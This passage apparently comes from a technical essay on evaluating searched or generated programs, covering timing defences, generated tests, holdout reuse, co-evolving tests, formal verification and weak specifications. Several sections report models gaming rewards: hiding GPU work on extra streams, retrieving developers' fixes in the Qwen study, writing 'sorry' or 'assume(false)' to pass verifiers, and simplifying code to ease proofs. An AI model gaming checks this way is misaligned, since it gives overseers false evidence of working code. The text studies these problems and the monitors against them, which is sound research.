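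If the evaluator has to use a clock, the candidate program should not be able to alter it. Lin and colleagues run each program in a separate process that the evaluator can end, and check before and after each run that the timing functions have not been replaced. To catch stored answers, they copy the inputs to a new place in memory for every run and recheck the outputs with random inputs. They also forbid extra streams, which blocks the trick found in *CUDA-L1* but penalises programs that use streams legitimately. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of AI chip, rejects any run whose timing can no longer be trusted, and does not publish exactly what triggers a rejection.

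Lin and colleagues also calculate the shortest time in which each task could finish, given how many operations a chip can do and how much data it can move per second. They inspect any program that appears to be faster. The calculation uses only the size of the data, so a program can sometimes beat this limit fairly, for instance by exploiting repeated values.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each GPU program in the software that runs a language model, rather than timing it alone, and measures how long a user would wait for the first word and for each later one. The timer runs in a separate process. A program can't shorten its measured time by hiding work on another stream, because the user's answer can't appear until that work is done. These full tests take longer, so a search that scores thousands of candidates might use them only for the best few.

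### Giving unfinished programs a second chance

None of these defences helps the slow but correct program. To help it, the evaluator needs to record time-outs separately from wrong answers. It can then give each program a range of possible scores, like the earlier bounds on true fitness. B's score on the ten tests is exactly 80%, but A's could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, so more time could change their order.

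An evaluator can use the information with little computing time by rerunning the most promising candidates with longer limits. For example, a search with 1,000 candidates could give one second per test to all of them, then ten seconds to the best 100, and then 100 seconds to the best ten. Each round takes at most 1,000 seconds per test, or 3,000 seconds in total, compared with up to 100,000 seconds if every candidate had the longest limit from the start. In Push, the stacks and a few settings contain the whole state of a run, so an evaluator can save more time by pausing a program and later continuing from the same point.

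A program that needs two seconds for every test scores zero in the first round and never reaches the second, however good it is. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can reserve some second-round places for programs with many unfinished runs and few wrong answers. Programs that never halt can also fit that description, so some of the extra time will always go to them.

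## Can better tests close the gap?

Rerunning unfinished programs with more time reduces truncation error but gives no information about untested inputs. Reducing sampling error requires more tests or better ones. A computer can produce millions of inputs in minutes, so the hard part is usually judging the outputs.

### Tests generated from the program itself

Many test generators take the expected output from the program they are testing. EvoSuite, a widely used generator for Java, searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible and records what the program currently does on them. The recorded tests can reveal later changes that break a correct program, but if the program already has a bug, some of the recorded outputs may be wrong.

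*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a function that should add two numbers but subtracts them when the first is 10. For the inputs 5 and 5, the test generator records the correct output, 10. For 10 and 8, it records the buggy output, 2, so a correct repair, which returns 18, will fail the test.

Yu and colleagues studied whether such tests could still improve automated repair. They ran the repair system Nopol on 224 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects. Nopol works out constraints from the tests and builds a new condition that satisfies them. Whenever Nopol found a patch, their method added EvoSuite's tests one at a time. If Nopol could still find a patch that passed all the tests, the method kept the new test. Otherwise, it discarded the test as probably wrong.

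Nopol originally found patches for 42 of the bugs, and only 2 were correct. To see what was wrong with the others, Yu and colleagues used the developers' fixes to correct the expected outputs of the generated tests. Nineteen patches broke something that had worked before and 13 left part of the bug in place, with 6 patches doing both. The remaining 14 wrong patches passed every generated test, even with the corrected outputs.

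Adding the generated tests to the repair process reduced the newly introduced faults in 16 of the 19 patches and removed them completely in 6, though 2 other patches got worse. Of the 13 incomplete fixes, 2 improved, 2 got worse and 9 stayed the same. The number of correct patches rose from 2 to 3. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), an earlier version of the study, also covered a Java version of GenProg. From its passing patches, the one that failed the fewest generated tests was selected. This changed which patches were selected but did not replace incorrect patches with correct ones.

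The generator has no description of what the program was meant to do, so it records the program's current outputs as the expected ones. A buggy program is right on most inputs, so most of these outputs are correct, and those tests can catch new faults. On the inputs that the bug affects, the recorded outputs are wrong, and removing those tests does not supply the correct outputs, which appear nowhere in the code.

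The wrong tests were also hard to find. EvoSuite produced at least one for 17 of the 42 bugs, and the method removed all of them for only 4. The method identified a wrong test by checking whether it conflicted with the developers' tests. But when the developers' tests were too weak to rule out a patch that kept part of the bug, they were usually also too weak to contradict a test that required the buggy behaviour.

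### Checking a property or a second program

An evaluator can sometimes judge an output without knowing the right answer, by checking a property that every right answer has. *Property-based testing* runs a program on many random inputs and checks such a property each time. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers, swapping the inputs should not change the result. A program that always returns the second number gives 9 for (3,9) but 3 for (9,3), and it fails this check on any pair of unequal numbers.

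A program that returns the smaller number passes this check. The evaluator can reject it by also requiring a result at least as large as both inputs, but a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, satisfies both requirements. If the result must also be one of the two inputs, only the larger number satisfies every requirement. Property-based testing thus produces tests with almost no effort, which reduces sampling error, but a specification error remains unless the properties fully define the task.

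For most software, nobody has written such a complete list, but almost any program should avoid crashing and misusing memory. Yu and colleagues describe Opad, a system that filters out bad patches by running them on random inputs and checking only these two properties. Opad can catch dangerous patches, but it would accept the earlier patch that stopped a program from drawing charts, because drawing nothing neither crashes the program nor misuses memory.

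*Differential testing* uses a second program as the oracle. If that program is correct, it supplies the right answer for any input, and sampling error depends only on how many inputs the evaluator can run. This works best when someone already has a correct program and wants a faster one. It does not help with a task that no program yet does correctly, and any mistake in the second program becomes a specification error.

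### How hidden tests wear out

A score on hidden tests is trustworthy as long as nobody uses it to choose the next program, but people who see a disappointing score usually change something and try again.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 hidden tests drawn at random from D, and a developer submits 20 versions of a program. Each version has a capped fitness of 80%, but they fail on different inputs. Their scores will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 87%. If the developer keeps that version, the hidden tests overstate its fitness by about 7 points. If the developer then submits 20 variations on that version, the overstatement can grow again, even if no version is better than the first.

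In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large this effect can become. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and a *holdout set* of another 10,000, which corresponds to the hidden tests. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no rule could predict labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label, used the holdout set to confirm each one, and combined the 500 strongest into a single rule. The rule scored over 63% on the holdout set because each confirmed attribute fitted that set slightly by luck, and combining 500 of them added up these small effects.

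Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits how much each answer reveals. For programs, the evaluator compares the visible score with the hidden score. If they are close, it returns only the visible score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering. In the simulation, with a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the rule's accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 of the attributes did carry information, the analyst still found a good rule.

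The method works because a long series of answers that all report "no discrepancy" reveals very little. If a developer asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the hidden tests, and the evaluator stops after the tenth answer that reports a problem, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible series of answers instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With the same tolerances as before, the earlier sample-size formula gives a requirement of about 5,700 tests instead of 69,600.

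An evaluator that gives a numerical answer to every question needs more hidden tests. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, the number of examples must grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, and no efficient method for arbitrary questions of this kind can do much better. A hundred times as many questions would take about ten times as many hidden tests.

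Thresholdout's budget lasts only when the visible and hidden scores usually agree. In SpecBench the hidden tests are harder by design, so nearly every query would reveal a discrepancy and the budget would soon run out. The evaluator would then have to write new hidden tests from time to time.

### Tests that evolve against the programs

An evaluator can keep changing its tests instead of hiding them. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried this on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps that each compare the items at two positions in a list and swap them if they are out of order. When Hillis evolved networks for lists of 16 items, they soon sorted most of the test lists, so most tests no longer separated the better networks from the worse.

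Hillis therefore evolved the tests as well. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* describes the scheme, in which a program scores more for each test it solves and a test scores more for each program that fails it. The best network Hillis found this way used 61 comparisons, one more than the best known at the time. In 2007, Andrea Arcuri and Xin Yao extended the idea to ordinary programs, using a formal specification to judge the outputs. In both cases the evaluator could judge any output, so test evolution only had to find inputs that exposed faults. Such tests reduce sampling error where it matters most, but their pass rate no longer estimates fitness, because the inputs are much harder than a random draw from D.

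Competition between tests and programs can also stall. If the tests become so hard that every program fails them all, every program gets the same score and selection can't favor the better ones. Researchers call this *disengagement*. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes milder tests as a remedy, by analogy with parasites that do better when they don't kill their hosts. Its results on sorting networks suggest that milder tests can help.

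The same principle guides some current training. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model on tasks that another model invented, each with its own hidden tests. They mostly aimed for tasks that the small model solved in about half of its attempts, and made new ones as it improved. For one task, they kept the tests fixed and changed only the description. The success rate was 0% when the description omitted a definition, 50% when it was precise, and 100% when it pointed to the faulty code. But tasks of the right difficulty can still have incomplete tests. On average, the tests checked only 28% to 38% of the requirements in a task's description, depending on the batch.

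### Training a test writer

A language model can also learn to write the tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that those programs fail. The test-writing model can read each program before writing tests for it. In a task to find three numbers that sum to zero, one program passed all the human-written tests but mishandled repeated answers. The test-writing model learned to try lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the mistake.

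Writing programs and writing tests require separate models. If one model did both and could see its own program, it could earn an easy reward by writing tests that the program was sure to pass. The test writer's reward also needs to balance difficulty and validity, since rewarding difficulty alone made training unstable and rewarding validity alone produced trivial tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues weighted the two equally, and kept a list of tests that earlier programs had failed so that later programs would not repeat the same mistakes.

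Training this way produced slightly better programs than training on human-written tests, by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points across three benchmarks, depending on model size. For the smallest model, hiding the programs from the test writer lowered the average by about 2 points, so reading the code helped it choose inputs. It did not need to know the right outputs, because the system ran every input through a correct solution and replaced any wrong answer.

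Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, do without the correct solution, though they still use some trusted tests during training. They also calculate when unreliable tests are worth having. Suppose a system generates many tests and picks the program that passes the most. Let a be the share of tests whose expected output is right, b the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and c the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

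$$\mu = a(1-b) - (1-a)c$$

More tests make the choice more reliable if μ is positive, with the chance of error shrinking exponentially, but less reliable if μ is negative. For example, μ is 0.38 when a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1. When a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3, it is −0.15, so a thousand such tests would almost certainly select the wrong program.

The formula also helps explain the Defects4J result. When tests are generated from the buggy program, they can expect the buggy behavior, so a patch that keeps the bug passes them and c is close to 1 on the inputs that trigger it. The same can happen when one language model writes both the program and the tests, because it may misread the task the same way in both. A shared misreading also breaks the calculation's assumption that the tests are independent of one another.

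### The Qwen team's study

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026) argues that checks must evolve with the model being trained, because no fixed reward stays effective as the model becomes more capable. According to the paper, a good check should be cheap, true to what the user wants, and hard to game, but existing checks usually have only two of these qualities.

The main experiments use bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. One measure reduces specification error by filtering these tasks before training. A language model explores each task's code, description and tests, and judges whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. The best version reached an F1 score of 81% against human judgements on whether the tests match, the harder of the two questions. Training on the tasks that passed the filter improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench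 Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

The other measure is a monitor that checks how the model reaches its solutions. The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off the network where a task did not need it. The model still retrieved material containing a solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. The monitor reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward for suspicious steps, such as searching for the original developers' fix. After each stage of training, another model looks for new tricks, and the team adds them to the monitor's list.

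The team calls a pass "hacked" if the attempt triggered the monitor and "clean" if it did not. The last column adds the two:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
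| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The paper's introduction credits the average result to the filter and the monitor together, but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor, so it measures the monitor's effect. The overall pass rate fell by almost 8 points, probably because the model could not solve some tasks without cheating. Clean passes rose by much more than that, so the monitor did more than relabel successes. However, the same monitor was used both in training and to decide which passes were clean, so if the model learned a trick that the monitor missed, passes that relied on it would still count as clean.

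The Qwen team found related problems where tests are not enough. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the pages in a browser avoided this and led to better results. For whole software projects, the team had a language model inspect the code and write its own tests. At first this evaluator often read the code without running it, and sometimes fixed a program's bugs before scoring it. With more detailed instructions, it picked the best candidate on 67% of tasks, up from 58%, but adding still more rules lowered this to 60%.

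The team also used engineers' reactions to a coding assistant as a training signal. After the opening request, 3.5% of the engineers' messages were positive and 20% were negative. A model trained toward responses that users accepted and away from those they rejected scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations.

### Undecidability or optimisation?

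In a footnote, the Qwen team cites Rice's theorem as independent support for the claim that verification can never be finished. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it gives little support to the team's main conclusion, that checks must evolve because models grow stronger. It applies equally to programs from weak and strong models, so it cannot explain why a check would work early in training and fail later.

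Updating the checks does not escape the theorem either, because a computer program that issues a new checker every week is itself a single procedure. For programs that always halt, its verdicts can eventually settle on the right answer, since more tests will eventually expose each incorrect program. For programs in general, no such procedure can eventually settle on the right answer in every case about correctness on every input. The answers to all halting questions would be enough to determine where each verdict settles, but they are not enough to decide correctness.

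The cheating the team observed has even less to do with undecidability. A copied fix is usually a correct program, and the objection is to how the model obtained it. The reward was meant to teach the model to fix bugs, and passing the tests was an imperfect measure of that skill.

Optimisation explains this much better. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including any shortcut the model finds, and a more capable model can find more shortcuts. The Qwen team also makes this argument, and its training curves support it. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while clean passes dropped sharply late in training.

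Even so, some fixed checks remain reliable under optimisation, and Hillis's task allows one. By a standard theorem about sorting networks, a network that sorts all 65,536 lists of sixteen 0s and 1s sorts every list of 16 items. If an evaluator runs all of these lists on a machine the search cannot tamper with, no search, however powerful, can get an incorrect network past the check. A fixed check fails under optimisation only if it accepts something the user does not want and the search can reach it, which is nearly always the case for open-ended software.

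The Qwen team's conclusion is therefore a plausible generalisation from experience, and the monitoring experiment tests only part of it. The team compared training with a monitor that it kept updating to training without a monitor. To find out how much the updates matter, it would also have to train a model with a fixed monitor and judge all three models by a check that none had trained against.

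## Can proof take the place of testing?

The check on sorting networks is reliable because a theorem extends the results of 65,536 tests to every other list. For many other programs, a proof can cover all inputs without any tests. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can judge every program correctly, but an evaluator can require a valid proof of correctness with each program it accepts. Rice's theorem does not rule out checking for such a proof, because whether a text contains one is not a semantic property. Two programs can behave identically even if only one comes with a proof.

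A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker compares each step with the rules, so it always halts with the right answer. Finding a proof is harder. A procedure can check every possible text in order of length, but it will run forever if no proof exists.

### A proof that covers every input

Here is the task of returning the larger of two numbers in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

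```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The lines that begin with `ensures` are the specification, which requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases. If a > b, the program returns a, which meets both requirements. Otherwise b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b, which also meets them. "Return the second number" has no such proof, because b is smaller than a for some pairs, such as (9,3).

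The proof shows that the program's true fitness is 1 for any distribution D. It also stays valid no matter how many candidates a search tried first, whereas a test score becomes less reliable as a search selects on it.

Programs with loops usually need an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Wiedijk notes in *A large routine* that Turing used this method in June 1949 to check a routine that computes n! = 1 × 2 × … × n by repeated addition. The routine keeps a counter r, which starts at 0, and a running result u, which starts at 1. The invariant is u = r!, which holds at the start because 0! is 1. Each pass adds up r + 1 copies of u and then raises r by one, so the invariant still holds. When r reaches n, the loop stops and u is n!. Turing also showed that the loop must stop, using a ranking function of the kind that static analysers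 look for. In Filliâtre's computer-checked version, *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, the ranking function is n − r.

Someone has to find the invariant, which is harder than checking it. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, compare *analysis*, which finds true statements about a program, with *verification*, which checks a statement supplied to it. They prove that the two are equivalent when there are finitely many possible statements, and that analysis is strictly harder when there are infinitely many. In the finite case, an analyser can run a verifier on every statement. In the infinite case, where the statements might be "x never exceeds 1", "x never exceeds 2" and so on, the analyser may never reach one that the verifier confirms.

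A version of Rice's theorem still applies to verification in this sense, because the verifier receives a statement without a proof. Dafny also has to find many proof steps automatically, and it sometimes rejects a correct program until the programmer adds hints.

Some correct programs have no proof of correctness. If every correct program had one, going through all possible proofs would confirm every correct program, and no procedure can do that. For example, a sorting program could first run the 748-state machine from earlier for as many steps as its input is long, and return a wrong answer if the machine has halted. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, the machine never halts and the program is correct, but those axioms cannot prove either fact. A search for a sorting program can still succeed, because it needs only one correct program that it can prove, and a program that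 leaves the machine out gives the same outputs and has an easy proof.

### Proofs from untrusted sources

A proof can be checked without knowing who wrote it or how. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this to let an operating system run other people's code in its most sensitive part, the kernel. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone running a program there must supply a proof that the program obeys it. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, extended the idea to any computer that receives code from an untrusted source. The receiving computer checks the proof quickly, without cryptography or outside help. If someone alters the program in transit so that it breaks the policy, no valid proof can accompany it.

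This division of labour suits program search. The search may use random edits or a language model and may take days to find one proof, while the evaluator only has to check it. However, a safety policy usually requires much less than correctness. For example, a program that always returns 0 would satisfy a policy against misusing memory.

### Languages in which every program halts

Some programming languages build part of the proof into their rules. Turner's *Total Functional Programming* proposes a language in which every program halts. A function may call itself only on smaller data. For instance, it can find the length of a list by adding 1 to the length of the list without its first item. Each call receives a shorter list, and no list can have fewer than zero items, so the calls must end. Telford and Turner's *Ensuring Termination in ESFP* requires the compiler to enforce this rule. Under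 a separate rule, a program that handles data that may be endless, such as the stream of requests to a web server, may run forever but must keep producing output.

A termination checker would reject the program that keeps subtracting 2 from its input until the value is 0, because the program runs forever on inputs such as 7. The programmer can fix this by allowing only even, non-negative inputs, or by making the program stop as soon as the value is zero or less.

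Other programs have no easy fix. One starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 7, this takes 16 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, so the program may well always halt, but a checker must reject it unless given a proof. The problem came up in CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks in the proof language Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that completing one of the tasks requires settling the conjecture, which was still open when they wrote.

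No language of this kind can express its own interpreter, a program `run(p, x)` that takes the text of any program p in the language and returns its output on x. McBride (2003), in *on termination*, gives the standard argument. Treat texts and outputs as whole numbers, and suppose that the language could express `run`. It could then also express this program:

```
def twist(p):
    return run(p, p) + 1
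```

Let t be the text of `twist`. Running `twist` on t returns `run(t, t) + 1`, but `run(t, t)` is itself the output of `twist` on t. The output would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible, so the interpreter `run` can't be written in the language. Yet `run` would always halt, because every program it runs halts. The language therefore leaves out at least one useful program that always halts.

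This drawback is often minor for a search. An interpreter that also takes a step limit passes the termination check because it can count down from the limit, and evaluators use a limit anyway. But the limit can then cause truncation error inside the program itself. Sosso and colleagues found that a few of the programs Claude wrote set the limit too low for some inputs and were therefore incorrect.

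A guarantee of halting does not ensure that a program meets its deadline, and it does not make correctness on every input decidable.

### Language models that write proofs

Proofs used to take so much human work that they were impractical for most projects, but language models have quickly changed this. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. A model usually had five attempts per task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. Verus, the third language in the test, verifies programs written in Rust.

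| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, which probably explains part of its lead. In Verus, the models also had to handle details such as numbers too large for their storage. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the program already exists and only the proof hints are missing, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 study.

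Models can also produce code that passes the verifier without a proof. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny, `assume(false)` lets the verifier derive anything, because everything follows from a false statement. A model could instead replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked these tricks by checking the submitted text and preventing the model from changing the specification.

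CLEVER requires more of a model, which must read a description in English, write a formal specification, and prove it equivalent to a hidden human-written one. The model must then write a program and prove it correct. In the original evaluation, models completed only 1 of the 161 tasks. Sosso and colleagues completed up to 59 with Claude Opus 4.6, although they also used better tools and allowed more time.

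Errors in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 15 cases, a specification required "the input is valid *and* the output is right" where it should have required "*if* the input is valid, the output is right". No program can satisfy the first version, because that version is false for any invalid input. GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct on 92.3% of the 78 tasks with sound specifications and no other defects.

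Larger projects are much harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 statements to prove about them. An agent had 90 minutes per project and had to prove every statement. GPT-5.5 completed 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual statements, but the rest often depended on a few facts about the whole project that it had not found. Of the statements GPT-5.5 left unproved, 14% had a submission that the grader rejected as cheating.

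Success is also rarer when the model must write the specification for a difficult task. According to figures cited in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 produced a complete verified solution to programming-contest problems in Rust 5.5% of the time. The paper's own system, which splits the work among seven agents, reached 7.8%, but the two had different budgets. Scores on older benchmarks rose fast, so all these rates may soon be out of date.

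### Specifications that accept too much

A proof removes sampling error, but specification error can be as large as ever. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output is sorted. This program satisfies the specification:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The specification requires that no item in the output be larger than a later one. An empty list has no items, so the proof is immediate. Yet the program gives the right answer only when its input is empty, and its true fitness for the intended task may be almost zero. The obvious repairs leave other gaps, as the input [5, 3, 3] shows:

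| Requirements on the output | A wrong output that satisfies them |
|---|---|
| Sorted | [ ] |
| Sorted, with the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Sorted, with the same length and the same set of values | [3, 5, 5] |
| Sorted, with each value as often as in the input | None |

Weak specifications are common in practice. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification *weak* if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and *strong* if it always allows exactly one. They found weak specifications in 3,323 (85%) of 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks. One program was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification, labelled strong in the benchmark, required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, even though the right answer for a ladder with a single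 rung at height 463 and a largest step of 1 is 462.

To find such cases automatically, Silva and colleagues make small changes to a program, keep the versions that still pass verification, and look for an input on which one of them gives a different output from the original. They show that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove that it allows at most one output for each input.

A weak specification is sometimes appropriate, since a route planner may be free to return any of several shortest routes. A specification that requires the smaller of two numbers is strong, but it is wrong if the user wanted the larger.

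Sometimes the specification is missing altogether. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, which states what must be true of a program's result. Dafny had checked things such as whether the programs would halt, but not whether their answers were right. The earlier system never asked for `ensures` lines, so the mistake is to treat the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

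Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Faulty specifications are a likely cause, though some failures could come from errors in translation or in the tests.

Proving a program correct is a poor way to discover that its specification is faulty. Sosso and colleagues' agents noticed only about half of CLEVER's faulty specifications while trying to prove programs correct. For most of the others, the agents proved that some program met the faulty specification. One remedy is to test the specification with programs that are obviously wrong. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a benchmark of 250 contest problems. The benchmark's designers tried to verify programs that return a constant or nothing, and none passed in the 234 cases where this check applied. The benchmark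 also runs verified solutions on the contest's original tests and under its time limits.

The time limits matter because most specifications do not mention running time. The earlier program that sorts by trying every possible order meets the strongest specification in the table above, but at a billion orders a second it could take 77 years to sort 20 items. Ye, Lou and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient method with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. A specification can include a limit on the number of steps, but then someone also has to prove that the program stays within it.

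A specification can also omit side effects. If it covers only the returned list, a program can meet it and still delete a file while sorting. The language can prevent this by giving programs no access to files.

### The 1979 critique

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against program verification. They said that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. They argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would read them, so they could never earn the same trust.

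De Millo and colleagues also argued that the step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal, so no proof can cover it. Real specifications are long and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing one line of a program could make its old proof useless. They predicted that a verifier would never report a program of realistic size as verified.

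That prediction was wrong. People have since verified real systems, including an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library, all listed by Silva and colleagues. The argument about unread proofs is also much weaker now, because a small program can check every step, and people need to trust only that program and the specification. Leslie Lamport, who answered the critique in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year, later credited it with excellent observations, but he objected that it offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing in a naive version of it.

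The point about specifications has held up much better. Silva and colleagues describe how other researchers disabled the code that stops IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers, from carrying out the same request twice. The damaged system still passed verification because the specification did not include this protection. The audit of CLEVER was the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues described, except that people read specifications instead of proofs. Changing verified programs can also still create extra work. On the harder projects in *Vero*, agents that rewrote one part of the code sometimes broke proofs elsewhere.

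De Millo and colleagues also warned that designers who believe a program cannot fail will remove its safeguards, making any failure worse. Their example was Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, whose designers had made no special provision for run-time errors. This is a good reason to keep testing verified programs. Testing is also useful before verification, since a few quick runs can eliminate most wrong candidates.

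### AI systems built from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the same strategy to AI. They call a system aligned if a *judge function* approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible AI system whether it is aligned. They therefore propose building systems only from components and operations with proved properties, and requiring every system to halt.

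The first half of the proposal is sound, and it gets around Rice's theorem in the same way as proof-carrying code. The proposal depends on the property still holding when the parts are combined. Components that each halt will still halt when one passes its output to the next, as in a neural network with a fixed number of layers. But correctness is often lost, as in the SpecBench database, where each feature worked alone but the combination failed.

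The second half is overstated. Melo and colleagues write that making halting decidable also makes alignment and other properties decidable. Their example is a network with L-bit inputs, for which an evaluator can run all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. This works because the number of inputs is finite. If input length is unlimited, correctness remains undecidable even for programs that always halt. A limit makes it decidable, but there are usually too many inputs to check. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the check may be impractical and suggest keeping the number of cases to around 2⁸⁰, but even that would take 38 million years at a billion cases a second.

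Halting is also the easy part, since language models already stop after a fixed number of words and a step counter can stop any agent that runs them in a loop. Melo and colleagues also suggest a reward that falls as time passes, until no result is worth the delay. Unlike a counter, this reward is certain to stop only a system that actually maximises it.

Their most practical suggestion is a filter. The judge checks each output during use, and if it rejects one, the system returns a safe substitute. This guarantees an approved output without any proof about the model, provided the model and the judge both halt. For a chatbot, the substitute could be a refusal. For a sorting program, the only acceptable substitute is the sorted list, so the filter would need a correct sorting program of its own.

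Melo and colleagues concede that halting does not guarantee alignment, that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and that their paper has no experiments. The judge is a specification, and it can be too weak in the same ways as "the output is sorted". It may approve each of an agent's actions even though together they do harm. If developers train the model on the judge's verdicts, training will favour any outputs that the judge wrongly approves.
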